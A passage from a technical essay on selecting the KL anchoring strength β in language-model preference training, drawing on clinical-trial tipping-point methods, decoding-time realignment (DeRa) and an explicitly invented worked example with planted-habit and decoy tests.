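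Adaptive methods need a different scale, because the starting weight doesn't show how much they end up borrowing. *Standardized Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) expresses the tipping point as the weight on the old data after the new data arrive. In its worked example, the tipping weight for a robust mixture prior is about 0.48. Similarly, a developer who adapts β during training should report the final KL divergence along with the starting β.

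Refitting a model at every strength can be slow. *Efficient Prior Sensitivity and Tipping-point Analysis for Medical Research* (2025) instead reweights samples from one fitted model to imitate other priors, and lowers a borrowing parameter in steps of 0.01. A similar approach is possible with language models.

### Turning the protocol into checks on a training run

Before training, a developer can write down the β values to try, the number of seeds, the stopping rule and the rule for choosing a winner. The stopping rule matters because picking the best-looking checkpoint from every run makes it more likely that the winner scored well by luck.

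Simulated conflict is harder to reproduce with a real dataset, because nobody knows the true preferences behind the data. A developer can address this by adding preferences whose truth is known. The test below is a proposal based on the trial simulations and the formulas in earlier sections, and no experiment has checked it.

1. Choose a few dozen harmless habits that a program can detect, such as writing the day before the month or ending a recipe with a storage tip. Sample the reference to find out how often it already follows each one.
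2. For each habit, write about 100 pairs of answers that are identical except for the habit.
3. For half of the habits, let a majority of the labels favour the habit. These are the planted conflicts, which the model should learn.
4. For the other half, label each pair by a coin flip. These are decoys, and there is nothing in them to learn.
5. Train with the planted pairs mixed in, then count the habits that the model follows more than half the time on new prompts.

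Decoys give the test something close to a false-positive rate. In 100 coin flips, one side often comes up slightly more than the other, and a small β magnifies the imbalance. The table shows how often perfect training would make the model adopt a habit that the reference follows 5% of the time, if each habit were independent of the rest of the data. In the last column, each label has a 60% chance of favouring the habit.

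| β | Adopts a decoy | Adopts a habit that 60% of raters prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 70% |
| 0.05 | 24% | 91% |
| 0.02 | 38% | 96% |
| 0.01 | 46% | 97% |

Lowering the strength from 0.1 to 0.05 adds a lot of learning relative to the extra errors, while lowering it from 0.02 to 0.01 adds almost none. These errors come from anchoring too weakly, whereas false positives in trials come from borrowing too much. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, so measured counts will probably be lower in both columns.

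A model that contains arbitrary habits shouldn't go to users, so the developer should train the final version again without the planted pairs.

Something other than the reward model has to judge the answers. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show why with a reward that depended only on whether a summary's length fell in a set range. As the anchoring strength β fell, the reward rose, but a separate language model judged the summaries to be worse. In their evaluations, the researchers also randomly swapped the order of the two summaries being compared, because a judge may favour the one in a particular position.

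Tests of retained skills resemble the safety data that the FDA expects from every trial, whatever its main outcome. The FDA also asks for the random seeds used in a simulated analysis so that others can reproduce it. A developer should likewise report the seeds for every β and how much the scores vary across them.

### Trying other strengths without retraining

A tipping-point analysis for β would be expensive if every value required a new run. Liu, Guo and colleagues avoid most of this cost by mixing the tuned model with its reference. Their method, decoding-time realignment or DeRa, follows from the formula for the ideal optimum. Write π_β for the optimum at anchor strength β. Dividing it by π_ref leaves exp(r/β), up to a constant. Raising that to a power λ gives exp(λ · r/β), which is the reward term for an anchor strength of β/λ. Multiplying by the reference again gives

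π_(β/λ) ∝ π_ref · (π_β / π_ref)^λ = π_ref^(1 − λ) · π_β^λ.

The mixture weights the reference's log-probabilities by 1 − λ and the fine-tuned model's by λ, so at λ = 0 it is the reference. If the model was trained at β = 0.1, setting λ = 0.5 approximates training at β = 0.2, and setting λ = 2 approximates training at β = 0.05.

This is exact for whole answers if training reached the optimum. Computing it would require rescaling over every possible answer, so DeRa mixes the two models' logits for each next token and samples from the result. This approximation loses information about what comes later in the answer.

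Suppose both models open an answer with A or B equally often. After A, they agree on the rest. After B, the reference gives one ending a 90% probability, and the tuned model gives the other ending 90%. The token-level mixture opens with A half the time at every λ. The exact mixture opens with A 62.5% of the time at λ = 0.5 and 11% of the time at λ = 2. In this invented case, the token-level mixture approximates the exact one tolerably well between the two models (λ = 0.5) but badly beyond the tuned one (λ = 2).

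The experiments partly support this. On summaries of Reddit posts, Liu, Guo and colleagues trained a T5-Large model at β = 0.1 and used DeRa to imitate values from 0.2 to 0.01. They then retrained at the same values and had the PaLM 2 model judge summaries of 1,000 test posts. The mixtures and the retrained models had similar win rates, even for λ above 1, and in both cases the results showed that 0.1 was too strong an anchor. When the researchers used DPO instead, the DeRa results suggested a larger β. On a different measure, how often a model ranks the preferred summary higher per token, the mixtures matched the retrained models closely at small λ but less closely as λ increased.

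Large values of λ also damaged the text. When the task was to rewrite a list of arguments without adding new ones, a small λ let the model invent content, and a very large λ made it copy the list word for word and lose coherence.

DeRa can also reveal a trade-off that a single score doesn't show. For Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained with DPO at β = 0.1, scores on the chat benchmark MT-Bench peaked near λ = 1 but were almost as high at 0.5. The researchers therefore retrained the model at β = 0.2. The retrained model scored 7.23 out of 10, compared with 7.37 for the original, but they report that it kept more of its mathematical ability.

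Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Averaging the models' weights takes less of both but gives worse results. Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest using DeRa to narrow the range and then retraining only at the promising values. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids the doubling by training one model to imitate the mixture's next-token probabilities.

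A more recent successor, *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026), combines models tuned on different rewards to predict what reinforcement learning on a new reward would produce. Scaling the combined change by a factor γ has the same effect as replacing β with β/γ, again exactly for whole answers and approximately for tokens. When the new reward combined existing ones, the predicted reward was often about as close to the trained model's as the reward from a second training run with a different seed.

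A mixture that matched the retrained model's reward didn't always resemble that model. With GRPO, the mixture was closer to the retrained model than the reference was in all 32 cases. With DPO, it was closer in only 13 of 32, although the rewards matched. These tests used a 0.6-billion-parameter model and mostly combined several rewards, so they are only indirect evidence about changing β alone. But a developer who uses DPO shouldn't assume that a mixture with the right score behaves like the retrained model. Hamidieh and colleagues also haven't tested whether their predictions reveal rare failures.

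To preview several strengths, it seems safest to start from the model trained with the smallest β that still gives normal text and mix it back towards the reference, which keeps λ below 1. A collapsed model is a poor starting point because it is far from the optimum that the formula assumes.

### A worked selection

Every number in this example is invented. A developer is training a chat model with DPO on 60,000 preference pairs, using the model's supervised fine-tuned checkpoint as the reference. The developer tries β = 0.1, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, with three seeds for each value. Each run makes one pass over the data and keeps the last checkpoint.

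The developer plants 20 conflicts and 20 decoys, each with 100 pairs. In each conflict, exactly 60 of the 100 labels favour the new habit. The reference follows ten of these habits 2% to 20% of the time and the other ten 0.1% to 1% of the time. It follows each decoy habit 5% of the time.

The developer writes down this rule before training:

1. Reject a β if average mathematics accuracy falls more than 2 points below the reference's 62.0%.
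2. Reject it if the model learns fewer than 12 planted conflicts or adopts more than 5 decoys, on average.
3. Among the values left, find the best win rate, and take the largest β within 2 points of it.

A language model from another family, which was not used to label the data, judges answers to 1,000 prompts against the reference's answers. The table gives averages over the three seeds, with counts rounded.

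| β | KL (nats per answer) | Win rate | Conflicts learned (of 20) | Decoys adopted (of 20) | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 58% | 9 | 1 | 61.8% |
| 0.05 | 13 | 64% | 14 | 3 | 61.5% |
| 0.02 | 31 | 66% | 17 | 5 | 60.4% |
| 0.01 | 70 | 65% | 18 | 8 | 55.1% |

β = 0.01 fails on mathematics and decoys. It also has a slightly lower win rate than 0.02 despite more than twice the KL, so the extra movement isn't buying better answers.

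β = 0.1 fails because the model learned only 9 conflicts. Longer training would hardly help. By the threshold for reversing a ranking, logit(0.6)/|m_ref|, an anchor of 0.1 rules out any habit that the reference follows less than about 1.7% of the time. That excludes ten of the 20, and the model has already learned nine of the rest. At 0.05 all 20 are within reach, so the six missing ones point to unfinished training.

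The win rates of the two remaining values differ by 2 points, and each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of prompts alone, so the rule selects β = 0.05. The separate runs support this choice, because one of the three at β = 0.02 lost 3.3 points in mathematics.

Next, the developer looks for the anchor strengths at which the results cross a limit. Mixing the 0.02 model with the reference at λ = 0.3 approximates a β of 0.067, and around there the number of conflicts learned drops below 12. Mixing the 0.01 model at λ = 0.6 approximates a β of 0.017, where the mathematics loss reaches 2 points. Anchor strengths between roughly 0.017 and 0.067 would therefore meet both limits, and the chosen 0.05 is fairly near the upper end of that range. The third rule would have selected 0.02 if its tolerance were 1 point instead of 2, and the developer should report this sensitivity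 along with the result.

Finally, the developer retrains at β = 0.05 without the planted pairs and tests the model on 1,000 unused prompts. It wins 62% of the comparisons and scores 61.4% in mathematics. The developer accepts the model because it still clearly beats its reference and has kept its mathematical ability.

### Where the trial standard does not transfer

No regulator or research community has agreed on an error rate for preference training. The limit of 5 decoys in 20 is a 25% error rate, ten times the usual limit in a drug trial. That may be fine for a harmless habit of formatting dates, but it would be far too high for a habit of giving unsafe medical advice. The FDA describes an approach that may transfer better, in which the sponsor weighs the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. A developer could similarly set a strict limit for dangerous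 behaviour and a loose one for style, though somebody would still have to judge the harms.

Planted habits also cover only the errors that the developer thought to plant. A trial simulation is limited by its scenarios too, but the trial that follows tests one stated claim about one drug, whereas a chat model can fail in ways that no one listed.

Evaluations also become less reliable with repeated use. Each new clinical trial recruits new patients, but developers often run the same benchmark on hundreds of models. Suppose several equally good models have scores with independent standard errors of 1.5 points. On average, the highest of four scores will be about 1.5 points too high, and the highest of 20 about 2.8 points too high. Models tested on the same prompts share some of this noise, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The FDA gives a related warning that reanalysing completed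 studies risks "overfitting to observed random highs".

DeRa makes this problem worse because it lets a developer compare a hundred mixtures, each with a different λ, without any extra training. The best mixture's score will then be partly due to luck. The written plan should therefore list the values of λ along with the grid of β, and the developer should not use the remaining prompts until only one model is left.
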